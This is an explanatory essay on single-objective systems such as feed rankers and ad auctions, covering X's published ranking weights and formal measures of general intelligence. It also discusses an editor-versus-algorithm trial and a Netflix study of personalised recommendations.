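# Narrow optimisation and general intelligence in systems with a single objective

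## What is a single-objective system, and how does one work?

A single-objective system uses one score to select all of its outputs. Social media feeds are the most familiar example. When a user opens the app, the software scores a large number of posts and shows those that score highest. Advertising exchanges, video sites and chess programs work the same way, each with a different score. Such systems influence what billions of people read and watch, and people disagree about whether a system that is very good at raising one number is intelligent, and whether it understands anything about what it does. Part of the disagreement comes from people using a few words in different ways.

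### Objectives, competence and intelligence

The *objective* of a system is the quantity that its builders train or set it to increase, such as clicks, minutes watched, advertising revenue or games won. In chess, the objective is also what the players care about, but on a social network it differs from what the company and its users want. The company may want contented users who return for years, and users may want to be informed or amused, but nobody can measure what one post at one moment contributes to either. According to an essay on social media algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, this is why platforms rely on *engagement*, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post a user is shown.

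A *proxy objective* is a measurable objective that people use in place of something harder to measure. Engagement is a proxy for the company's long-term revenue and, more loosely, for the user's benefit. The choice of proxy has large effects. According to the same essay, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012, which filled the site with misleading and sexualised thumbnails, and then switched to ranking by expected watch time.

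One score may combine several signals. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions", which added up predicted likes, reactions, comments and reshares. A feed ranked by this sum still counts as single-objective, because the sum alone determines which of any two posts ranks higher.

*Narrow competence* is high performance on one task or a small family of tasks, with little or no ability outside them. A pocket calculator has it. *General intelligence* is the ability to perform well, or to learn to, across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of it. Neither definition depends on how many objectives a system has, so whether a single objective keeps a system narrow is an empirical question.

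### Three senses of understanding

"Understanding" is harder to define, because people use the word for at least three different abilities. A mathematics tutor who prepares pupils for an exam can illustrate all three.

*Predictive understanding* is the ability to predict the score. A tutor has it if they can tell from a term's homework which pupils will pass, even if they have no idea why some do better than others.

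*Causal understanding* is knowing what produces the score well enough that the skill still works when conditions change. Suppose the tutor finds that a pupil keeps losing marks by mishandling fractions. The tutor can correct this, and the correction still helps after the exam board rewrites the paper.

*Purposive understanding* means knowing what the score is meant to measure. A tutor with this understanding knows that marks are there to show whether pupils can do mathematics, and so would not count high marks from a leaked exam paper as a success.

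A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Many people who forecast exam results well could not teach, and a tutor may know exactly what raises marks without ever having considered what marks are for. In a social media feed, predictive understanding would mean forecasting that a user will click on a post, and accurate forecasts establish only this kind of understanding. Causal understanding would mean knowing what about the post, the user or the moment causes the click. Purposive understanding would mean grasping that the click stands in for something of value.

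### How a recommender system builds a feed

A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. The most detailed recent account of a large one concerns X (formerly Twitter), which published the code behind its "For You" feed on August 13, 2026, including the numbers it uses to weigh different user reactions. The new codebase is roughly 10 to 15 times the size of the old one, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, written for a Russian security news site, that the release also contains the code that trains the prediction model.

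Published code has limits as evidence. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code backwards from the user's screen and found 13 points where it depended on models, services, label lists or settings that X had not released. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs. The August release supplies working weights, which the 2025 version lacked, but does not address this second problem.

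The system starts by collecting a pool of candidate posts, because no platform has time to score every post for every user. xAI's *x algorithm*, the code's documentation, describes two sources: posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from strangers that a retrieval model finds. A retrieval model represents users and posts as lists of numbers and uses them to pick out posts that look promising for that user. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. People chose the sources and wrote the rules that discard duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. The lists of numbers come from training on past behaviour.

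**Predicting reactions.** For each candidate post, X's ranking model, Phoenix, estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, block its author, report it and so on. JOPR counts about sixty such predictions. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. Most of the system's learning happens in this step. A model of this kind learns by reducing the error in its predictions, mainly by finding out how similar users have reacted to similar posts. Engagement rises because later steps put the posts with promising predictions at the top.

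Engineers used to do much of this work by hand. Facebook's EdgeRank, in use around 2010, ranked each item using a manually programmed estimate of how close the user was to the person posting, a manually chosen weight for the type of item, and the item's age, with newer items ranking higher. An engineer had to decide that photos should rank above text, whereas a trained model can learn that photos work for one user and event notices for another. The forecasts are still rough. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

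**Combining the predictions.** The system then turns the probabilities into one number. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the rule as a weighted sum,

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight on that reaction. They point out that the two ingredients differ in kind. Estimating the probabilities is forecasting, while setting the weights is a judgment by the platform about what each reaction is worth. Antipov lists the main weights in the August release:

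| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending in a direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Each weight in X's code multiplies the chance that the person about to see a post will react in a given way, not the number of people who have already done so. X's developers added a comment on August 14 to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a like is more than a thousand times as probable as a report, so the large weight on reports only ensures that a rare event has a noticeable effect on the score. If a post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the chance of a like adds 0.025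 to its score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

**Ordering.** Phoenix scores each post separately, so a user's favourite author could fill the whole screen. X's engineers wrote further rules to prevent this. An author's first post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down towards a floor of 25%. Posts from strangers keep 75%. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, and a further procedure spreads similar posts apart. The system selects 50 posts, runs safety checks that remove some of them, and shows 35. The newsletter post *x just open sourced its algorithm* quotes X's claim from January 2026 to have removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb. That claim may describe the prediction model's inputs fairly well, but not what happens to its predictions afterwards.

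**Logging.** The system records what the user does with each post it shows. People decide which events to record and how to interpret them. If someone responds to the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, that may reflect their taste or just a habit of paying more attention to the top of a list. The system has no record of how a user would react to posts it never showed them, which is one reason for testing little-seen posts on strangers.

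**Retraining.** The log becomes training data for the next version of the model. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which users' behaviour produces data, the data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what users see, and what they see affects their behaviour. Click records therefore partly reflect earlier rankings, and small early differences between posts can grow large.

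### A worked ranking

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. A feed has two candidates for its top post, and the model has made three predictions about each.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The platform weights a like at 1, a comment at 10 and a share at 5. Post A scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. Post B scores 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.65 and goes to the top.

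Someone at the company then decides that comments are a poor sign of quality and cuts their weight from 10 to 1. Post A now scores 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.26 and Post B scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20, so A now ranks above B. Users would notice a different feed, perhaps a calmer one, but the system has learned nothing new and its forecasts are the same as before.

Learning can also reverse the order. Suppose the weights stay at 1, 10 and 5, but retraining on fresh data lowers the predicted chance of a comment on Post B from 0.05 to 0.01. Post B's score drops to 0.25, below Post A's 0.35. A change in weights and a change in forecasts can look the same in the feed, so a change in what the feed shows is weak evidence about what the system has learned unless one can see both the forecasts and the weights.

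X routinely changes its weights. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. Li and Gao report that the August 2026 weights cut the reply to 5.0, which lowers the ratio to 10 to 1. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that month that staff had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, because angry replies had been causing people to see more posts written to provoke anger. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces the statement. By JOPR's reading, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts from accounts that follow each other. This looks like the same change, but it makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen.

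The adjustments have continued since. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's account of the December 2026 code, gives the weight on "not interested" as −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August, and the weight on a like as 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order unchanged. Relative to a like, "not interested" now counts slightly less, having fallen from about 86 times the weight to about 79. The same release checks whether posts have been labelled as fishing for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force, because the final switch is missing from the public code.

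### Advertising auctions

Advertising uses the same arithmetic, with money in place of the weights. When a page has a free slot, the platform runs an automatic auction that ends before the page finishes loading. In a common arrangement, each advertiser bids the amount it will pay for a click and owes nothing if nobody clicks. The *expected value* to the platform of showing an advertisement once is the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, so the highest bid is not necessarily worth the most.

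Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 per click and the model predicts a 1% chance that this user will click. Showing the advertisement is worth 2 cents on average. A second advertiser bids only $0.50, but the predicted chance is 5%, so its advertisement is worth 2.5 cents and is shown instead. If advertisers pay what they bid, the platform can expect $25 over a thousand showings instead of $20. Many auctions charge the winner only the smallest bid that would still have won, which here is $0.40 per click, since 5% of $0.40 equals the rival's 2 cents.

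The work is divided much as it is in the feed. Advertisers choose their bids, the platform's staff choose the auction rules, and a model learns the click probabilities from past behaviour. Errors in the model cost the platform money. If the true chance of a click on the cheaper advertisement were 3% and not 5%, the platform would earn an average of 1.5 cents each time it showed that advertisement, when it could have earned 2 cents by showing the other one.

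A click is also a proxy, and advertisers have learned to exploit it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus. People click on advertisements so rarely that a picture counts as a success if even one viewer in a thousand clicks on it, perhaps out of morbid curiosity. Clicks don't measure the disgust of the other 999 or the reaction of the person who clicked and left at once.

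## How can skill at one task be told apart from general intelligence?

Narrow competence can reach a very high level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of chess programs like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

We need a measure that covers more than a single task to say how narrow a system with a single objective is, or to compare it with a different system. Researchers have proposed several measures, but they disagree about what to count. A system that only ranks a feed is a good test case for each.

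### Optimisation power

In October 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested measuring how small a target a system manages to hit. *Optimisation power* is how improbable an outcome a system reaches, measured against a stated baseline and ranked by a stated preference. To calculate it, one ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best, counts those at least as good as the one the system achieved, and converts the result into bits:

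optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Each extra bit of optimisation means the target was half the size. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post from 2023, gives the example of a system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the system has exerted log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2 bits.

Suppose a feed ranker picks the single best post from 1,024 candidates. A uniform random draw would do as well only 1 time in 1,024, so the choice amounts to 10 bits of optimisation. For a pool of a few thousand posts, like the one on X, the figure would be 11 or 12 bits.

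The ranker then does the same for the next user and exerts another 10 bits. If it serves a million users whose feeds do not affect one another, the total is 10 million bits, because a random process would have to get all million choices right at once. This total comes from using one ability a million times. Yudkowsky noticed the same thing about Deep Blue. Its programmers wrote the program once, but the machine has to search for good moves in every game, so its total keeps growing. People who judge how impressive the machine is tend to count only the work of writing the program.

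The number also depends heavily on the baseline, the process that would have produced the outcome if the system had not acted. Here is the same top post measured against three baselines.

| Baseline | Chance of a post at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the 1,024 candidates | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Random draw from 1,048,576 posts on the whole platform, of which this is the best | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
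| Last year's ranker, which finds a post as good a quarter of the time | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |

All three baselines are valid. The first isolates the ranking step, the second also counts the earlier step that collected the candidates, and the third measures a year's improvement. But a claim that a ranker exerts a given number of bits means little without a stated baseline.

The choice of preference matters just as much. Judged by its own score, the ranker exerts the full 10 bits, since it always puts the post with the highest score first. It exerts fewer when judged by what users click, because its forecasts are rough. If the top post is only the 256th best of the 1,024 for the user's benefit, the ranker has exerted 2 bits by that standard, since 1,024 ÷ 256 is 4, or 2².

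Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*, which means reaching improbable, preferred outcomes in many different areas while using few resources. He did not equate it with raw bits. The feed ranker fails the cross-domain condition, however many users it serves.

### Efficiency, wealth and power

The efficiency condition has caused more argument. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* describes it as dividing optimisation power by the resources a system needs, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building it. Some such condition seems necessary to avoid rating evolution as highly intelligent, because evolution has produced extremely improbable organisms. In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky argued that human engineers with the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have done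 far better. A feed ranker also depends on a great deal of earlier optimisation, through its engineers' work and its training on past behaviour.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. Economists would instead use a production function, which describes how output on a given task depends on each input and feature. For a feed, it would describe how total clicks change with more computing power, more data, a better prediction model or a larger audience. This would separate effects that a single ratio combines. For example, doubling the audience might double the clicks without any change to the model. Someone would still have to decide which inputs and features to call intelligence.

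Yudkowsky conceded that dividing bits of optimisation by computing steps was naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but outcomes at the 80-bit level are about a trillion times rarer, so the second mind may well have the better design. He accepted that the best one could hope for might be a partial ordering, in which some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. He was not persuaded that production functions would do better, because they work best with inputs and outputs that people can add up and price. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and relying on market prices only leaves whoever sets the prices to work out what things are worth.

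A commenter on the post, Toby, raised a different difficulty. If a program must output 10 million binary digits with no two neighbouring digits different, only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a correct answer is worth 9,999,999 bits. If the digits must instead play as a pleasant song, many more sequences qualify and the answer is worth fewer bits, yet writing a song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short solution immediately, and that a mind guessing blindly would find it harder than the second. This is a fair defence of optimisation power as a measure of rarity, but it also means that bits do not measure how much thinking a problem takes. A feed ranker, for example, can find the highest score by simple sorting once it has its predictions, and the hard part is making good predictions.

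Hanson's other objection was that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Requiring success across many domains only partly answers this, since money is useful in most of them. For example, the feed ranker exerts 100 bits of optimisation on a site with ten users and 100 million bits on a site with ten million, though the program is identical and no cleverer. It has more *reach* on the second site, meaning how many people a system affects, how often and how strongly, because a company installed it there.

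The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) came to a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, after someone challenged his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Patel concluded that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to make many people cooperate, and much less from skill at scheming. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel adds that training AI systems on tasks such as coding makes them smarter in a way that does not correlate strongly with power.

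One reader replied that extreme power may also depend on charisma, ambition and a taste for risk, even if intelligence is a strong input. This seems right, and Patel's examples don't establish how much intelligence contributes. They do show that we can't infer people's intelligence from their results unless everyone starts from the same position.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give every system the same starting position. They combine expert definitions into one informal statement, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then express it mathematically. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins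 both coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
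- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight on the environment. It halves with every extra bit of program length.

Weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight as a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do well on average under these weights.

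An invented example with only three environments shows the effect on a specialist.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a rewarded action | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Alternating between two actions | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A complicated game | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | 0 |

The simple learner scores 0.6/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.0875. The specialist plays the complicated game perfectly and scores about 0.000001.

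Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue. It earns a high reward in chess, but their measure gives little weight to an environment as complex as chess, and Deep Blue does badly in every other one. They compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it picks up some regularity in almost every environment, so it has higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue. They also point out that Kasparov would remain a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

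The feed ranker, like Deep Blue, scores low. It does well in only one environment, which has almost no weight because any program that described the habits of a platform's users would have to be extremely long. It could not even make a move in a game that only required alternating between "up" and "down". Every agent in this framework pursues one reward, including AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, so the ranker's single objective does not explain its low score.

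The score depends on what one counts as the agent. A finished ranking model has a tiny score. The learning procedure that produced it might have a much larger one if engineers could run it in other environments and let it learn from the rewards. People who disagree about whether a feed algorithm is intelligent may sometimes be judging different things, some the model and others the learning procedure.

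Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. One can often find a short program that describes an environment, but no general method can prove that it is the shortest, because some shorter candidates keep running with no sign of whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating Υ by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. Such a test would cover only a sample of the infinite set of environments. The weights also depend on the choice of computer or programming language, and a different choice can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, but they have no complete solution.

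They also differ from Yudkowsky over efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They would even accept a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent, provided it worked across a wide range of environments. On this view, using vast amounts of data and computing power does not make a feed ranker less intelligent.

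### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, takes the opposite position on stored answers. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a fixed task, either by building in rules or stored solutions or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. High performance achieved in either way is little evidence of how the system would handle something new.

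People are easily impressed by a skilled machine because, in a person, skill at something like chess is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program can reach the same skill by a completely different route, and the intelligence that went into it belongs to the researchers who designed it. Chollet concludes that no task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

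Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, for a system that reaches a given level of skill,

intelligence = average over a set of tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

*Priors* are what the system knew before it began learning, including whatever its designers built in. *Experience* is the information it received while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations it must handle differ from those its priors and experience prepared it for. The *scope* is the set of tasks, and any claim about a system's intelligence is relative to a scope.

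Suppose two feed rankers start with the same built-in knowledge and learn to recommend recipes equally accurately, but one needs 100 million recorded reactions and the other needs 10,000. They would score the same on an accuracy test, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent within that scope, because it gained the same skill from one ten-thousandth of the experience.

An ordinary feed ranker has a very large denominator, which consists of its log of past behaviour and its engineers' choices. Its generalisation difficulty is modest, because tomorrow's users and posts mostly resemble today's. A bookseller who can suggest a suitable novel to a stranger after a two-minute conversation might recommend less accurately than the ranker and still score higher on this measure of intelligence.

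Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, like Chollet's measure, favours learning from little data. It adds up reward over an agent's whole life, so an agent that takes a long time to learn loses reward in the meantime. Unlike Chollet's, it makes no deduction for knowledge that the agent had at the start. The table of precomputed answers would therefore score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure and poorly on Chollet's, because everything it can do comes from prior knowledge.

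Priors are hard to measure. A company can count the entries in its log, but it has no obvious way to express an engineer's choice of input in the same units. Chollet's formal version uses algorithmic information theory, so its exact values can't be computed, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity can't. His practical proposal is a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which relies only on an explicit list of priors close to those people are born with. If every test-taker starts from roughly the same knowledge, differences in the results are better evidence of differences in learning.

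Chollet considers tests of skill entirely appropriate when the task as first specified is all that anyone wants from the system. A company that only wants more clicks from its present users can judge its ranker by clicks. The company needs to know how well the ranker generalises once it expects the ranker to handle situations that the designers did not plan for.

### Success plotted against difficulty

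José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who specialises in evaluating AI, and his colleagues proposed a metric that separates how much a system can do from how evenly it does it. They assign a difficulty to each task in a collection and plot the share of tasks the system solves at each difficulty. The area under the curve measures the system's capability. The *generality metric* reflects how sharply the curve falls, and is highest when the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none above it.

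Two hypothetical agents attempt tasks whose difficulty ranges from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Agent B solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. Both have an average score of 0.5, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

One can read each curve as describing an agent's limit on a randomly chosen kind of task. Agent A's limit is always 5. Agent B's could be 10 for half of the kinds and 0 for the other half, which also averages 5 but has a standard deviation of 5. The metric defines generality as the inverse of the standard deviation, so Agent B's generality is 1/5, while Agent A's has no upper bound because its standard deviation is zero.

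The generality metric does not measure breadth of domains, the usual meaning of generality, because it is calculated only from the tasks in the collection. Suppose every task is a feed to rank, and the difficult feeds are those for new users with little history. A ranker that succeeds for everyone with at least a month of history and fails for everyone else has a sharply falling curve, and so scores very high on the metric, although it can only rank posts.

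Suppose the collection also contains tasks such as translation, arithmetic and chess, and one task in ten at every difficulty is a ranking task. If the ranker solves all the ranking tasks and nothing else, its curve is flat at 0.1, with an average limit of 1 and a spread of 3. An agent that solved every kind of task up to difficulty 1, but nothing harder, would have the same capability and no spread. A small child is closer to the second agent, able to do a little of almost everything.

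The metric does not show why a curve is flat. Agent B might be a specialist that has mastered half of the subjects, or it might fail at random on half of its attempts in every subject. An evaluator would have to look at results by subject to find out.

A test of general intelligence also depends on how difficulty is measured. Counting how many people fail a task would build human strengths and weaknesses into the result. An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, avoids this by using the complexity of the pattern. Legg and Hutter reproduce some of its questions, in which the test-taker continues a series of letters. The series "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with "m", while "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has a complexity of 14 and continues with "d". Complexity is a less reliable guide to difficulty outside such puzzles. Legg and Hutter note that an extremely complex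 environment can still be easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

### Is a test of generality just another task?

All of these approaches face the objection that doing well on a test of general intelligence is itself a single task, because the test is a specific set of problems with a specific scoring method. Developers can train a system for the test, and a high score may then show only skill at that test.

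Chollet observes that winning entries on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, are often so specialised for the competition that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about IQ tests. A computer with separate algorithms for shape patterns, number series and verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ and might be next to useless for anything else. The same test works better on people because they don't answer it with algorithms written for IQ questions.

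Chollet proposes testing how well a system learns new skills, using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Specialised preparation then helps much less, because the developers do not know what to prepare for. It can still help somewhat if the tasks all come from one recognisable family, such as puzzles on coloured grids. Developers can then build in knowledge of that family, and the score again reflects this knowledge as well as intelligence.

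Legg and Hutter distinguish the definition of intelligence from tests for it, using randomness as an analogy. A sequence of digits can pass every statistical test for randomness that anyone has tried and still follow a hidden rule. When this happens, mathematicians look for better tests and keep the definition of randomness. Legg and Hutter argue that, similarly, a system that scores well by exploiting a particular test shows that the test is flawed, not that their definition of intelligence over all computable environments is wrong.

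Despite that reply, any measure that ranks some systems as more intelligent than others has to favour some problems. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no problem-solving method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour environments with short descriptions, Chollet favours a stated scope and a list of human-like priors, and the generality metric depends on whichever tasks the evaluator collects. Humans have no special claim to be the neutral standard either. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is set up to process information from the human senses, and they leave open whether a person would score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms.

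Generality is always relative to some range of problems, but the ranges can differ enormously in size. A developer can store the answers to a hundred fixed questions but not to billions of varied problems, so a system that keeps solving fresh samples from those billions must have some method that works on problems it has not met. A feed ranker is easy to judge because it can attempt almost no tests outside its own job. Systems that do well on many published tests are harder to judge when it is unclear how much their developers prepared them for those tests.

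## Do such systems outperform people at the task they are given?

Chess and Go programs beat the best human players, and the rules of each game determine who has won. No such rules exist for ranking feeds or writing advertisements. A platform can show that its new ranker gets more clicks than its old one, but this does not show how well a person would have done. The trial of AdLlama, Meta's model for writing advertisements, also compared it with another model. Comparing a system with people requires giving both the same job and similar audiences, and judging them by the same measure. One of the largest trials of this kind took place on a German news site.

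### An editor against an algorithm

From December 2017 to May 2018, the site let an algorithm choose one article on its homepage for some visits and left the whole page to an editor for the rest. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) describe the results in a working paper, *The Editor and the Algorithm*. The site had over 20 million visitors a month and earned most of its money from advertising, so its editors also cared about clicks. The topics they chose for the homepage were largely those that readers clicked on most. Clicks are therefore a reasonable way to compare the algorithm with the editors, although an editor may sometimes choose a story because it is important.

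An editor chose and ordered the roughly 80 articles on the homepage. Each time someone opened the page, the site randomly showed either the editor's order or a version with a different fourth article, chosen by an algorithm. The algorithm estimated how likely the visitor was to click on each of several hundred categories of news, then picked an article from the most promising category. This typically moved the article up about ten places. The algorithm based its estimates on the visitor's past clicks and what other people were reading at the time. For new visitors, it had only the latter. The trial's registry entry, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (2019), reports over 100 million visits in total.

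| Comparison | Clicks on the algorithm's choice, relative to the editor's |
|---|---|
| Simple average over all visits | −1.1% |
| Same user's visits with and without the algorithm | about +4% |
| Users with about 50 earlier visits | +18.5% |
| Six days without new personal data | −11% |

On a simple average, the editor did slightly better. The 4% gain appears only when the researchers compare each returning user's visits under one condition with the same user's visits under the other. This comparison leaves out people who came only once, who made up about 20% of the sample and about whom the algorithm had no personal data. Because the site assigned visits at random, the simple average is a fair estimate for its actual traffic.

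The algorithm did better the more often a user had visited. The editor was ahead for users with up to three earlier visits, but the algorithm took the lead at about five, and its advantage stopped growing at around 50. The algorithm matched the editor even without any personal history for people who read much the same news as everyone else. It did badly at first for people with unusual tastes, but improved most for them as their histories grew.

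A programming mistake created an unplanned test of how the algorithm performed without recent data. The code had 2017 as a fixed value for the year, so from January 1 to 6, 2018, the algorithm received no new personal data and kept using December's. Clicks on its choices fell below clicks on the editor's, and the gap widened each day, though less for users with long histories. This is good evidence that recent data matters, since the site was still assigning visits at random and both groups saw the same week's news.

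The algorithm also did worse than the editor when the news was surprising. The researchers found this during unexpected developments in the talks to form a German government and on days when German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics. The algorithm also did relatively worse across all days with an unusual surge of interest in some topic, about a fifth of the total. An editor can recognise a big story before anyone has clicked on it. The algorithm has little data on breaking news to guide it, according to Ananya Sen, one of the researchers, in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Examines Algorithms vs. Editors*.

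Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) published the final version in *Management Science*, with the same general pattern. The algorithm did better on average, and the editor did relatively better when personal data was scarce or preferences varied more. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation* (2023), a university summary, adds that experienced editors did better against the algorithm than less experienced ones. The published paper also estimates from its results that the best combination of editor and algorithm would raise clicks by up to 13%, but a site would have to try the combination to confirm this.

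The gain seems to come from matching articles to readers, not from readers liking to have something chosen for them. The site did not tell visitors about the experiment, and in a separate test with 1,413 German internet users, the researchers found that labelling a randomly chosen article "Recommended for you" made no difference to clicks.

The result applies to a narrow task. Journalists wrote every article, an editor chose the 80 candidates, and the fourth slot received only about 3% of the site's clicks. The working paper estimates that automating the whole order would bring in about $18,270 a month in extra advertising revenue, compared with $7,200 for a data scientist's salary and benefits. That estimate assumes the gain from one slot would apply to the entire page. Clicks also don't measure everything a newspaper may care about, such as the range of topics users read, which was narrower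 when the algorithm chose for them.

### How much personalised ranking adds

Netflix has a far larger recommender system, which fills most of the homepage. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), most of them Netflix employees, estimated its effect in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They built a statistical model of what people choose to watch, using the viewing records of about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025, when the catalogue had roughly 7,000 titles. They then simulated replacing Netflix's recommendations with simpler ones.

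Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Random recommendations would lower it by 16%, and showing everyone the most popular titles would lower it by 12%. The third alternative, *matrix factorisation*, would lower it by only 4%. Netflix used this method about ten years earlier. It represents users and titles as lists of numbers, as X's retrieval model does with users and posts. By these figures, a basic version of a decade-old method provides two-thirds of the gain over a popularity list.

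These results come from simulations, so their reliability depends on the model's accuracy. The researchers checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch. However, the simulations assume that users would trust poor recommendations as much as good ones, so the true losses could be larger.

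None of the alternatives to Netflix's system involved a person. A popularity list, like an editor's page, shows everyone the same thing, but whether an editor would beat it may depend on how good the editor is. The 12% therefore measures the value of personalising the page, not Netflix's lead over human editors.

The same study also explains why a high success rate can exaggerate a recommender's effect. Users who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than the average user who is not. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, 51.3% of that difference would remain if Netflix removed the recommendation, because the system picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 6.8% is the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and 41.9% arises because the chosen users respond more strongly than others would.

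### Formulas and experts with the same information

The German algorithm had a record of each reader's clicks, which the editor did not use. A test of whether a machine has better judgement than a person would give both the same information. Psychologists have run such tests for decades, using much simpler machines.

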